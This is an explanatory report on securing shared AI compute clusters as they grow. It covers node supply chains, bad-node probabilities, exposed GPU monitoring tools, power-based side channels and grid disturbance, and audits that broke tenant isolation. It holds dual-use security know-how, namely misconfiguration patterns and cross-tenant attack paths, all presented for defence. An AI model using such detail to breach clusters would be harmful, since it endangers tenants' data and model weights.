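# Security of Large Shared AI Compute Clusters and the Governance of Capacity Additions

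## What is a shared AI cluster, and what does adding capacity to it involve?

A shared AI cluster is a large group of servers used by more than one team, customer or workload. Each server carries chips for machine learning, and fast networks connect the servers so that they work almost as a single computer. Companies train and run their AI models on such clusters, and public research centres operate them for scientists. The clusters therefore hold training data, private prompts and model weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model), which are what their users most want to protect. Security here means keeping these from people who should not have them and keeping the computation correct.

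Shared AI clusters need governance because they keep growing. A capacity addition is any step that brings more AI chips, called accelerators, into use. It usually connects machines that someone else built, and sometimes still owns, to machines the operator already trusts. Someone has to decide whether this is acceptable, and on what evidence.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. That trend is based on ten data points. When Epoch AI's researchers added realistic noise to them, the yearly growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 around a central estimate of 3.3. The largest site in Epoch AI's dataset is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns. It has 1,246 megawatts of power for computing, and its peak arithmetic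 speed equals that of about 1.475 million NVIDIA H100 chips. The power figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the same site second, at 946 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

A site is not necessarily a single cluster, because the buildings on a campus may have no fast network between them, and an operator can divide one campus among many users. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators in five buildings, with 150 megawatts of power. It is part of a planned one-gigawatt cluster.

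### From the chip to the cluster

Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), though Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. A node is one server, including its ordinary processors, accelerators, memory, drives, network cards, and the firmware on all of them. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* describes a reference design in which each node is a flat tray with two processors and four GPUs. Eighteen trays fill a rack, and NVLink, a very fast internal network, connects the rack's 72 GPUs. Sixteen racks make a pod of 1,152 GPUs, and the design allows up to 64 pods, or roughly 74,000 GPUs. A separate "core pod" houses the control machines, the storage and the firewalls. Operators sometimes modify this design. Meta, for example, spreads its 72 GPUs over two racks, which leaves room to double each GPU's network bandwidth.

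Beyond the rack, three networks matter.

- The backend network links accelerators in different racks during training. In Meta's cluster it gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second.
- The frontend network connects nodes to storage, to users and to the rest of the data centre, at 200 gigabits per second per GPU in the same cluster.
- The management network is how operators switch on, configure and repair nodes. NVIDIA's design gives each tray a single one-gigabit port for it, so the slowest cable on the machine is also the one that offers the most control over it.

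The backend gets its speed from remote direct memory access (RDMA). *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that RDMA lets the network card move data straight from one node's memory to another's, with little work for the processors on either side. A refinement of RDMA lets the card read and write GPU memory without going through the server's main memory. RDMA can run over InfiniBand, a dedicated network technology, or over Ethernet.

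Vendors label the networks differently. Cisco lists frontend, storage, backend and out-of-band management networks, while NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* lists compute, storage, in-band and out-of-band. Clusters also differ in how they divide traffic among networks. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with two physically separate networks, one for training traffic and the other for datasets, checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) and cluster management. A separate management network is a design choice, so a given cluster may not have one.

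Turning the hardware into a service also takes storage and a scheduler. Storage comes in layers, from cheap object stores for raw data to fast parallel file systems and the drives inside each node. The scheduler is software that decides which nodes run each job. Slurm is common in clusters that descend from scientific computing, while Kubernetes manages containers, which are packaged programs that share a machine's operating system. In the 504-GPU cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a central manager makes the scheduling decisions and a small program on every node, the agent, carries them out. The manager therefore cannot use a new node until the agent is running on it.

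### Four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered SP 800-239, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones by function. The scheme comes from NIST's earlier guide to supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024).

| Zone | What it holds | Typical connection to a node |
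|---|---|---|
| Access | Logins, data-transfer machines, and the gateway that receives requests to AI models | Frontend network |
| Management | Scheduler, node configuration, identity management, monitoring and logs | Management network |
| Computing | The nodes and their accelerators | NVLink within a rack, backend network between racks |
| Data storage | Training data, checkpoints, finished models | Frontend or a dedicated storage network |

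On this map, a new node belongs to the computing zone, but its cables lead toward all four zones. This matters because, according to the supercomputer guide, most of these file systems leave access control to the operating systems of the nodes that mount them (attach them for use). Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to mount such a file system has complete control of all the data in it. An unfamiliar node in a cluster may therefore be one of the machines that control access to files, unlike an unfamiliar laptop on an office network, which normally has to request each file from a server.

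The map omits the factory and the landlord because Guo and Tomlinson leave the supply chain and the building, along with the power and cooling controls and the staff, to a separate effort.

### The smaller computers inside a node

Firmware is software that is stored on a hardware component and runs below the operating system. Wiping the drives and reinstalling everything on them does not remove it. Motherboards, GPUs, network cards and storage controllers all have their own firmware.

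The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the motherboard that lets an operator control the server remotely, even when the main operating system is off. It can restart the machine, change how it boots and install new firmware. It also reports temperature, fan speed and power draw over the management network.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. Operators often use DPUs to enforce isolation, the barriers that stop one tenant from seeing or affecting another, because the card can keep filtering traffic even when a tenant controls the rest of the server. NVIDIA's reference design puts its DPU, the BlueField-3, on the frontend network and uses other cards on the backend. A BlueField card in NVIDIA's DGX systems has its own BMC, so one node can contain several machines that each need updates and passwords.

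A root of trust is a hardware component whose keys and first code people trust without further proof. It checks the next piece of software before that software runs, that software then checks the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. A common example is the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on many motherboards.

Attestation builds on this. The hardware signs a report containing measurements, or digital fingerprints, of the firmware and software the machine has loaded. The report is of little use until someone compares these measurements with reference values, which are measurements known to be good. A match shows that the machine loaded the listed versions, but not that those versions are free of flaws.

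### The parties

At least six parties have a hand in a node.

- The chip maker designs the accelerator and writes its firmware.
- The server maker assembles boards, chips and network cards into a working machine.
- The landlord supplies the building, the power and the locks. Under colocation, several companies keep their own machines in one landlord's building.
- The operator runs the cluster and controls the management network.
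- The tenant is a customer or team whose work and data the operator must keep apart from everyone else's.
- The model developer owns the weights, and may be a tenant, the operator, or a third company whose model a tenant uses.

One company can fill several of these roles. Meta, for example, designs its own racks, runs its own data centres and trains its own models in them. At other sites, the roles are split between companies. In Epoch AI's table, Oracle owns the hardware at the Abilene site in Texas and OpenAI uses it. At Lake Mariner, the owner is Fluidstack and the users are Anthropic and G42. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, so the owner's AI work runs at the same site as a competitor's. Epoch AI notes that rental arrangements are often secret, so outsiders can't list the owners and users of many sites.

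Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among these parties. Tenants want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and operators want protection from whatever code tenants bring. This description is useful, but it leaves out the chip maker and the server maker, who set up the machine before any of the three parties has access to it.

### Five ways to add capacity

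The most common way to add capacity is to join nodes to an existing network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* advises buyers who start with fewer nodes to install the switches and main cables for a full unit anyway, so that later nodes can plug into the unused part of the network. This is good engineering, but it also means that later nodes can be added without a redesign that would force someone to review the whole cluster. Meta does something similar with entire buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes one backend network that spans several nearby data centres and takes in more of them over time. The links between sections have less capacity than the network inside each section. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the machines in one section could send 2.8 times as much traffic as the links to other sections can carry.

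A new site brings new staff, new suppliers and perhaps a new landlord, as well as new machines. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. They also open in stages. Epoch's estimates for Abilene rise from about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 to about 510,000 in May 2026 and roughly a million in its later dataset. Any approval that covers "the site" therefore covers a long series of separate deliveries, most of which arrive after the first customers have started using it.

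Renting is quicker. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Their customers use machines that the neocloud chose, configured and still administers, and they typically cannot see the management network. Large cloud companies also rent from neoclouds. Epoch lists Microsoft as the user of a CoreWeave site and of Nscale's hardware at Sines in Portugal. Microsoft's own customers may therefore not know whether Microsoft operates the machines they use or rents them from another company.

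Linking sites for one training run can increase the number of accelerators available to a single job without adding any new chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fibre network that connects its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with each other and with older supercomputers, so that machines of different generations form one system. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* refers to "a network of sites supporting that one job". However, Epoch's researchers call clusters that span several campuses uncommon and say that developers have demonstrated them only below the frontier scale. Their caution seems right for now, because *Infinite scale* gives no size for any run that spanned the two sites and also describes the link as a way to move varied workloads around.

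Finally, software can request more machines automatically. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centres that turn their hardware into an on-demand pool, so that workloads can expand at peak times without manual set-up. The operator has usually admitted those machines long before, and the request only moves them from one user to another. But if the pool includes machines rented from a provider, the same request can bring in another company's hardware within minutes. A person made the decision earlier, by setting the limits and choosing which pools the software could use.

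### One node, from factory to scrap

Adding capacity begins before the new node exists. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta plans for a new accelerator 6 to 12 months before its general availability, using limited performance and power data from the vendor. The operator plans a building around the accelerator before engineers can test it.

The chip maker has control at the factory, where it installs the first firmware and, if the chip has a root of trust, the keys that later checks depend on. The server maker takes control next and adds a motherboard, a BMC, drives and network cards, many from other suppliers and each with its own firmware. The finished machine then goes to a carrier and perhaps a warehouse, and during this time the people who will rely on the node cannot see it.

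Delivery can involve two handovers. In a colocation building, the landlord's staff may receive the crates, and the operator takes over only when its own staff cable the node, power it up and replace the factory passwords. The operator then tests the node. Meta's engineers, for example, run representative workloads, measure the real power draw and correct the settings they had guessed during planning. Security checks, including attestation, also belong at this stage.

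The next step is admission, in which the operator decides to accept a checked node and gives it credentials and network access. Before this, the operator can keep a bad node on a test network, where it can do little harm to other machines. Once admitted, the node can mount file systems and exchange data with its neighbours over the backend. Some control also passes to a tenant, depending on the contract. A tenant with a container controls a slice of the machine, while one who rents "bare metal" controls the whole server for the length of the lease. When that lease ends, the operator takes back a server that an outsider has been running.

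Even a cluster that never grows keeps taking in new hardware, because few nodes go long without a repair. Hardware failures in AI data centres occur daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. A technician, who may work for the operator, the landlord or the vendor, takes the node out of service and swaps a part. The replacement was made and shipped separately and has its own firmware, so the repaired node is partly a different machine and needs to be admitted to the cluster again.

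When retiring a node, the operator should revoke its credentials and erase its drives before a reseller, a recycler or the vendor takes it away. If the credentials remain valid after the node leaves, a machine that now belongs to someone else is still a member of the cluster.

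## How does rapid growth change what an attacker can reach?

A large cluster gives an attacker more machines, suppliers and staff to target than a small one, even if the large cluster stopped growing years ago. A cluster that is growing fast also contains machines that nobody has finished checking. The operator can fix this second problem by adding machines more slowly, but that doesn't reduce the number of targets the cluster already has.

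### More parts, suppliers and people

A thousand new trays of the kind in NVIDIA's reference design add 4,000 GPUs to a cluster, along with thousands of management controllers and network cards. A thousand copies of one part share the same flaws, so adding them helps an attacker less than adding a kind of part the operator has never used before.

It is less clear whether growth brings in more suppliers. An operator whose usual vendor can't deliver enough will look for another. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, which reports on a risk list by the security company Lava, links the scarcity of GPUs to new data centres that settle for less suitable processors with weaker isolation. But Guo and Tomlinson call the AI hardware supply chain "concentrated" and poorly secured, and they blame intense demand. If they are right, many growing operators depend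 on the same few companies, and an attacker inside one of those companies could reach all of those operators. Neither source has figures on whether growth increases the number of suppliers.

New sites also need technicians, guards and contractors, and vendors' repair staff need access too. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such insiders could steal or sabotage models, or expose them by accident. They also count AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as insiders, and an operator can add agents much faster than it can hire people. The added risk depends on what each insider can do. A technician who can open only one row of racks is a local risk in a cluster of any size, but an administrator whose password works on every node becomes more dangerous with each delivery of hardware, even without new permissions.

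Growth tends to leave a cluster with a mix of software versions. Nodes that arrive months apart come with different firmware, newer accelerators need newer drivers, and operators rarely update everything at once because they would have to halt jobs in progress. Attackers look for the machines that missed an update, and Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen since 2018. Even experienced operators struggle to keep versions in line. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for the research firm SemiAnalysis and got very different results from two environments at Microsoft's Azure, a provider they rate highly.

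### The chance of a bad node

Suppose that each new node has a chance p of arriving with a serious defect, such as tampered firmware, and that the nodes are independent of each other. The chance that one node is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that all n nodes are fine is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one bad node is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that any one node is bad, is 0.0001, a cluster of 10,000 nodes has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad node. That value of p is only an illustration, but the formula shows how quickly a tiny risk per machine adds up. A test that catches nine out of ten bad nodes lowers p to 0.00001, which reduces the chance for 10,000 nodes to 9.5%.

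What an attacker can reach from the bad node depends on how the operator has divided the network. The last column of this table assumes separate groups of 500 nodes.

| Nodes | Expected number of bad nodes | Chance of at least one bad node | Average share of nodes in a group with a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 4.9% |

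On an undivided network, a single bad node exposes every other node, so the average share of exposed nodes equals the chance in the third column and rises towards 100% as the cluster grows. If the network is divided into groups of 500 nodes, the share stays at 4.9% however large the cluster becomes. This is a strong reason to divide a network before enlarging it, provided the barriers between groups hold. But a training job that uses 10,000 nodes needs a group at least that large, so the clusters that train the largest models benefit least.

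The formula doesn't hold when nodes share a cause of failure, as they usually do. Operators typically install the same software image, a prepared copy of the operating system, drivers and tools, on every node of a given type. Suppose that this image has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a backdoor and that the nodes have no other defects. The chance of having at least one bad node is then 0.01% at any cluster size, compared with 63% for 10,000 nodes with independent defects. The expected number of bad nodes is one in both cases, but independent defects would probably affect at most two nodes, while a backdoor in the shared image would affect all 10,000.

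An attacker who wants to get into a large cluster has good reason to target the system image, the update server or the maker of a common part, because individual servers they tamper with may never be installed in that cluster.

### Machines in use before anyone has finished checking them

Little's law, a rule in queueing theory, implies that the average number of unchecked nodes equals the rate at which nodes arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays unchecked. If 1,000 nodes arrive each week and checking each one takes two weeks, about 2,000 nodes are unchecked at any moment.

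The operator can keep those 2,000 nodes on a test network, where they earn nothing, or put them into service and finish the checks later. If the delivery rate doubles, the operator has to halve the checking time to keep the number of unchecked nodes at 2,000. Epoch AI estimates that capacity at the largest site doubles about every seven months. The number of nodes grows more slowly because each newer node does more computing, so checking time doesn't have to fall quite that fast.

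Little's law also holds only if the people doing the checks keep up. If a team can check only 800 of the 1,000 nodes added each week, its backlog grows by 200 a week and passes 10,000 within a year. By then, managers will be looking for checks to drop so that the team can catch up.

Nanos and colleagues received an InfiniBand cluster that its provider had not finished setting up. Isolation on InfiniBand depends on several keys, including a partition key, which controls which devices can communicate with each other, and a management key, which prevents an unauthorised machine from changing the network's settings. The provider had not set a management key. When the testers raised this, the provider said that the cluster had not completed production commissioning and that it had left the key out in its rush to hand over the machines.

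The provider had also set up the partitions incorrectly. It had placed the testers' four nodes in a private partition, as it should, but had left them in the default partition with every other node on the network. The four nodes failed a basic connection test with each other, yet the testers could find 80 nodes on the shared network from them. No firewall was active on the nodes. The provider also held a single key with full administrator access to every machine, so anyone who stole it would have had the same access. The provider had to correct the network configuration before the tests could go ahead.

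This is the most direct example of haste leaving a gap, because the provider itself blamed haste. But it is only one case, and a provider might rather admit to rushing than to not knowing how to configure its network. A routine test of whether the four nodes could communicate with each other would have caught the partition fault before the customer logged in.

### Repairs never stop

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives a sense of how often large clusters fail. It records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about 7.8 a day. Scaled up to 100,000 GPUs, this becomes

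(419 ÷ 54) × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 interruptions a day,

or roughly one every half hour. The estimate assumes that the failure rate per GPU stays the same, and newer hardware may do better or worse. The result is consistent with Guo and Tomlinson's remark about daily and sometimes hourly failures, though they give no rates.

Many interruptions end with a restart or a software fix. If a third of them led to a replaced part, which is a guess, technicians would replace about 16 parts a day, or 110 a week. If each repaired node went through the same two-week check as before, about 220 would be waiting at any time, even in a cluster that had not grown. Each repair also puts a person with tools in front of an open server. An operator whose checking team moves on after delivery week will therefore miss a steady flow of new hardware.

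### Lava's risk list and its scans

Lava's Forge list ranks ten risks, mainly by severity. According to SecurityWeek, the top five are compromised firmware and hardware, weak networks and interconnects, unsafe isolation and reuse of machines, insecure management networks, and a compromised supply chain. Lava ranks these highest because they sit below the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. The next four are facility systems, data handling, gaps in certification and transparency, and insecure operational services. Slow patching is last because it is the easiest to detect and fix.

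Lava attributes these risks mainly to the use of systems designed for trusted operators to serve unrelated customers. That explanation concerns sharing, so it would also apply to a cluster that grew slowly. The ranking is also the judgement of a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, and is not based on a count of incidents.

In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava's researchers searched the internet for DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that reads the temperature, workload, memory use and errors of GPUs and publishes them for monitoring software to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that they found more than 2,000 servers with over 12,000 GPUs, which Lava valued at about $100 million. None of the servers, which belonged to nearly 300 organisations, required a password.

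An outsider could see which GPUs each server had and how busy they were. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that nearly 60% of the GPUs were idle when Lava looked. The researchers also found 12,096 servers where Node Exporter, a more general tool, revealed details of high-speed network cards, including firmware versions. An attacker who knows the exact version can look up its published flaws.

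Outsiders could connect to these tools, although the assumption was that only the operator's own monitoring system would. About a quarter of the servers running DCGM Exporter also exposed a diagnostic function that an outsider could overload until the monitoring crashed, which could slow the AI work on the same machine. Lava's team first took this for a mistake by operators, but then reproduced it with NVIDIA's unmodified official package. Hundreds of servers had the same weakness because they ran the same software, which is an example of the shared-image problem. The shared software also made the repair easy. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 4.8.2, and the diagnostic function is now off by default. Operators should also keep monitoring tools on private networks behind a firewall. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), a public record of the flaw, rates its severity at 8.2 out of 10.

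Lava's scans counted exposed servers, not attacks, and its total includes consumer graphics cards as well as data-centre GPUs. The 12,000 GPUs are a tiny part of the world's supply, far below the capacity of Colossus 2 alone. The breakdown by country is unreliable. Help Net Security puts 1,967 of the GPUs in China, while The Vanguard USA, reporting on a later post by Lava, puts 4,724 there out of a similar total. Lava warns that an internet address does not prove where a machine is.

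The scans also cannot show how often cloud companies make this mistake, because customers sometimes make it. The largest group of exposed servers was at Voltage Park, a GPU cloud company. The company confirmed that customers had installed all 71 of the exposed DCGM Exporters there and most of the 672 copies of Node Exporter. A cloud company may therefore have an exposed tool on its hardware that it did not install and does not know about.

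### Links between sites and shared buildings

When an operator links two sites, an attacker who gets into the weaker one may be able to reach the stronger one. The cable between them is also a target. Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept or alter traffic. Dedicated fibre such as Microsoft's reduces this exposure, but it still runs for long distances outside secured sites. Lava notes that backend networks are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. Operators may accept that inside a locked hall, but they should reconsider it before extending the same network to another city.

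Colocation creates a risk of spying between companies, because a competitor's staff may be allowed in the building, within a few metres of the machines they want to learn about. The landlord usually measures each customer's electricity use, which is enough to show roughly when a large training run starts and ends. Guo and Tomlinson mention physical tampering on shared infrastructure and side-channel attacks, in which someone learns secrets from indirect traces such as timing or power use.

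A power reading can show that a company is training a large model, but it doesn't give an attacker the model itself. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a more active method, in which a malicious program varies a GPU's power draw so that the electromagnetic interference carries data out. The attacker needs a program on the machine and presumably a receiver nearby. This channel would probably be too slow for stealing model weights, but it might be fast enough for passwords and encryption keys because they are short.

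### Can a tenant disturb the power supply?

*Bit2Watt* is mainly about how a tenant could harm a building's power system with a job that stays within the tenant's permissions. GPUs draw much more power when they calculate than when they wait, so a tenant who controls the job also controls part of the electrical load. Ji and colleagues consider a paying customer with no special privileges who makes many GPUs switch between high and low power in a coordinated rhythm.

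Reported switching rates exceed 6,000 times a second, which common monitoring tools barely register. The concern is that rapid swings in demand can upset inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, as they constantly adjust their output to match it.

The study combined mathematical analysis and simulations with experiments on real GPUs and solar inverters. Its main result is for a one-megawatt local power system that gets 90% of its supply from small sources such as solar panels. When an attacker controlled 1,000 GPUs, current distortion (the ratio of current at unwanted frequencies to current at the grid's own frequency) reached 46.8%. The damping ratio fell to −0.27, and a negative ratio means that oscillations grow instead of dying away. Safety equipment might then disconnect the computers. In the most extreme simulations, failures spread through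 the wider grid.

These figures come from a worst-case model in which all the GPUs switch in step. The attacker would also control a huge share of the load. Meta's 150-megawatt cluster has about 1.8 kilowatts of power for each accelerator, and at that rate a one-megawatt system could run fewer than 600. Scaling the result up to large sites is also shaky. Ji and colleagues extrapolate from a change of nearly one kilowatt per second on a single older GPU to more than 1,000 megawatts per second for a data centre. That would take about a million such GPUs, but the large facilities they describe have upwards of 100,000.

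Ordinary training already causes power swings, and Ji and colleagues credit Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA with ways to smooth them through software, GPU settings and energy storage in the racks. These methods would probably also weaken an attack, or at least its slower swings. The result is relevant to an operator that lets one tenant rent most of a building with its own solar supply, but much less so to one with a small tenant at a large site on a strong grid. In either case, the fix is for the people who schedule jobs and the people who run the power system to test fast load changes together.

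### The case that growth makes clusters safer

Large operators have security advantages. A company with 100,000 nodes can afford a full-time firmware team more easily than one with 500. Large operators also have to automate, since nobody can configure 100,000 machines by hand, and automation applies the same settings every time. Nanos and colleagues list the lack of automated installation among the bad designs they found, because it leads providers to pass machines from one tenant to the next without setting them up from scratch.

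Uniformity also helps defenders. When every node should be identical, one careful review covers the whole group, and a node that differs stands out. New hardware is often better protected too. Guo and Tomlinson point to significant advances in hardware roots of trust and in confidential computing, which shields data while a machine is processing it. A growing operator gets these features sooner than one that keeps its old machines.

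AMD makes a related argument about a flaw in its own GPU monitoring tool, which could let an outsider change GPU settings without a password. It says firewalls and restricted traffic in modern data centres greatly reduce the practical risk. AMD has an interest in saying so, and Lava's scans found more than 2,000 servers where NVIDIA's equivalent tool had no such protection. But the argument is probably right for operators that have these controls.

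Growth probably helps an operator that already has good automation and keeps its network divided. It is more dangerous for a young company that is still building those systems while it takes deliveries. Uniformity is a risk even for a good operator, because a mistake in the common image or the theft of a common key affects every node at once.

### Is speed the cause?

Lava's chief technology officer, Yakir Kadkoda, argues in Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* that neoclouds are adding GPUs faster than they can secure them, while customers rush to use machines without knowing the risks. This is plausible, and the queue calculation shows how it could happen. But the queue calculation is the only one of the three that depends on how fast a cluster grows. The other two, the chance of a bad node and the number of repairs, depend on its size.

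Some of the worst gaps are also too old to have been caused by the current rush. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava found 36,872 management controllers reachable from the public internet, about two-thirds of which had a password weakness publicly known since 2013. Neglect also seems more likely than haste to explain why one provider in SemiAnalysis's tests ran cluster software more than two years out of date.

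None of this evidence isolates speed as the cause. To do that, researchers would have to compare similar operators that grew at different rates, or follow one operator before and after it started growing faster. Lava's published results don't include the growth rates of the organisations it found, and SemiAnalysis tested only providers that agreed to supply a cluster. Operators could answer much of the question if they recorded when each node arrived, passed its checks and first ran a customer's job, and what faults turned up later.

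## How do tenants get past the barriers between them?

A tenant may be able to reach another tenant's work without discovering a new flaw. In SemiAnalysis's 2026 tests, published flaws and misconfigurations were enough. How far the tenant gets depends on the operator's other defenses.

### Six barriers

Containers are the weakest barrier in common use. They share the server's operating system, so they keep tenants apart only if no tenant can exploit a flaw in that system or in the privileged helper programs that run beside it. A tenant who escapes from a container can take over the server and every other container on it.

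A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines on a server apart and gives a tenant less to attack than a full operating system does. If the hypervisor fails, though, the tenant can again reach every other tenant on that server. Nanos and colleagues consider it risky to rely on virtual machines as the only barrier on shared hardware, though less risky than relying on containers alone.

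An operator can give each tenant whole nodes so that no two tenants share a machine. This protects tenants only if the operator cleans every node before reassigning it, because otherwise one tenant can leave something behind for the next. Tenants also usually get root access (full administrator rights), which lets them probe every network the server is connected to and sometimes the server's DPU. The management software in NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* keeps a node on an administrative network between tenants and whenever the node's configuration is unknown. Leading AI labs generally rent whole machines and give the neocloud at most read-only access to the labs' own systems.

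The fourth barrier is separate control software. Kubernetes has a control plane, a set of programs that record what each tenant is running and decide which node runs it. Tenants who share a control plane typically each get a namespace, a labelled section of the same system. If the permissions on any namespace are wrong, a tenant may see the names and locations of other tenants' workloads, and a tenant who gains administrator rights can start programs on any node. Some operators therefore give each tenant its own control plane. This protects the records and commands, but it doesn't separate tenants whose containers run on the same node.

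Networks need barriers of their own. Ethernet switches can divide traffic into virtual networks, InfiniBand has partition keys, and Kubernetes can block traffic between workloads unless a rule allows it. If these are configured badly, a tenant can find other tenants' machines and try to connect to them, even when every tenant has dedicated nodes.

Storage permissions determine who can open which files. Many supercomputer file systems leave the nodes to check these permissions, which is safe only if the operator controls the nodes. When tenants have root access, the storage server has to check permissions itself. If this check fails, the breach is the most direct of the six, because the tenant gets the training data or model weights without having to break into another machine.

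### What SemiAnalysis found

SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 and found failures in all six. Earlier rounds had mostly checked whether software was up to date, but this one grew into full security audits. Nanos and colleagues looked only for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. They usually compared a version number with the oldest safe version or checked a setting. For some flaws, they also built working demonstrations, partly with the help of AI models, so that providers could reproduce the problem.

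The researchers could see information about other tenants through open management networks, frontend networks that weren't divided by tenant, missing or wrong InfiniBand keys, storage servers that didn't enforce permissions, and monitoring dashboards. They also escaped from containers and gained root access to the host machine. They list escapes from virtual machines too, although the example they describe in detail got no further than the virtual machine. In some places they could read other tenants' data, including on services that answer AI requests from the public. On one cluster, a combination of faults let them run their own code in another tenant's environment.

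The customers whose information the researchers could see included banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies, though much of what the researchers describe is metadata, such as the names of machines and projects. When they ran code across the barrier, the target was a second account they controlled.

Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found and how to fix it, and set a 90-day deadline. When providers were slow, didn't reply or became confrontational, SemiAnalysis informed their customers, prospective customers and investors. This seems to have worked, since no deadline expired, but the only evidence for some of the fixes is the provider's written assurance. The longer-term problem is that only a handful of the providers had an automated way to follow security notices, and most of the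 others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

The results cover only 25 providers, all of which agreed to take part, out of the 209 that SemiAnalysis was tracking in November 2025. The firm doesn't name the providers in its worst cases, so customers can't check whether they use one of them. It doesn't say how many clusters had each fault, so readers can't estimate a failure rate. SemiAnalysis also makes its money from research on this industry, and the article promotes its next set of provider ratings.

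Providers may also have fixed problems before the tests. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) report in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* that they sent out the criteria before the previous round, and some providers then patched critical flaws they had only just heard about. If the same thing happened in 2026, ordinary customers may have worse clusters than the testers did. But a normal customer might have received the unfinished cluster later and in better condition.

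### Outdated control software that tenants shared

The cluster where the testers ran code across the barrier between tenants used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant a virtual Kubernetes control plane. The provider had chosen Shared Nodes mode, in which tenants' workloads run on a common pool of machines. It also had tenants share parts of the underlying control plane, and it moved machines between tenants without setting them up again from scratch.

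The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical servers. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date. The rule that should have blocked traffic between tenants wasn't working properly, and the program Kubernetes uses to control each node was reachable at a public internet address. Nanos and colleagues counted three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code in its environment, and built a demonstration of one in an afternoon.

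One of the other tenants sold access to open AI models directly and through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. Its users had probably never heard of the cluster's provider. An attacker on the cluster could have read their prompts and might have been able to change the answers they received. Changing the answers would be worse, because some people let coding agents run commands from a model's answer without asking first. An attacker who got past the barrier between two tenants could then take control of a computer belonging to one tenant's customer.

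The provider fixed the problems after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its maker's advice. The maker's own account, vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), published in September, mainly argues that the provider ignored the documentation. The documentation tells anyone who needs strong isolation to use a different mode, Private Nodes, which gives each tenant its own machines. vCluster adds that even Private Nodes need a separate virtual network for each tenant.

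This criticism of the provider is fair, but the provider may not have been able to follow the advice without first upgrading. vCluster made Private Nodes generally available only in August 2025. If the two-year-old software on this cluster included vCluster itself, that version predated the release, and the neglected updates may have been a bigger cause than the choice of mode.

The riskier mode exists because, according to vCluster, the company designed the software in 2021 for teams inside large companies, who need less protection from one another than strangers do. CoreWeave used Shared Nodes in its older cloud service, then spent years building its own Kubernetes service because it needed stronger isolation. vCluster sells software for building AI clouds, so it gains if other providers don't build their own. Still, it sensibly warns that an operator picks an isolation model before the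 first customer arrives and that changing it later is expensive. If the model is weak, any nodes the operator adds before changing it are weakly isolated too.

### A monitoring key that could read every tenant's data

Another provider ran one monitoring system for all its tenants. The system stored measurements and logs in a Prometheus database and showed each tenant its own share on a Grafana dashboard. When the testers first logged in, the dashboard showed their own four nodes and a machine that belonged to someone else.

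The testers reported this to the provider and kept looking. They found that the dashboard separated tenants only on the screen. It connected to the database with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, so anyone who took the key from the dashboard and queried the database directly could have seen them all. This was how the testers came across the intelligence agency, the banks and the telecoms companies.

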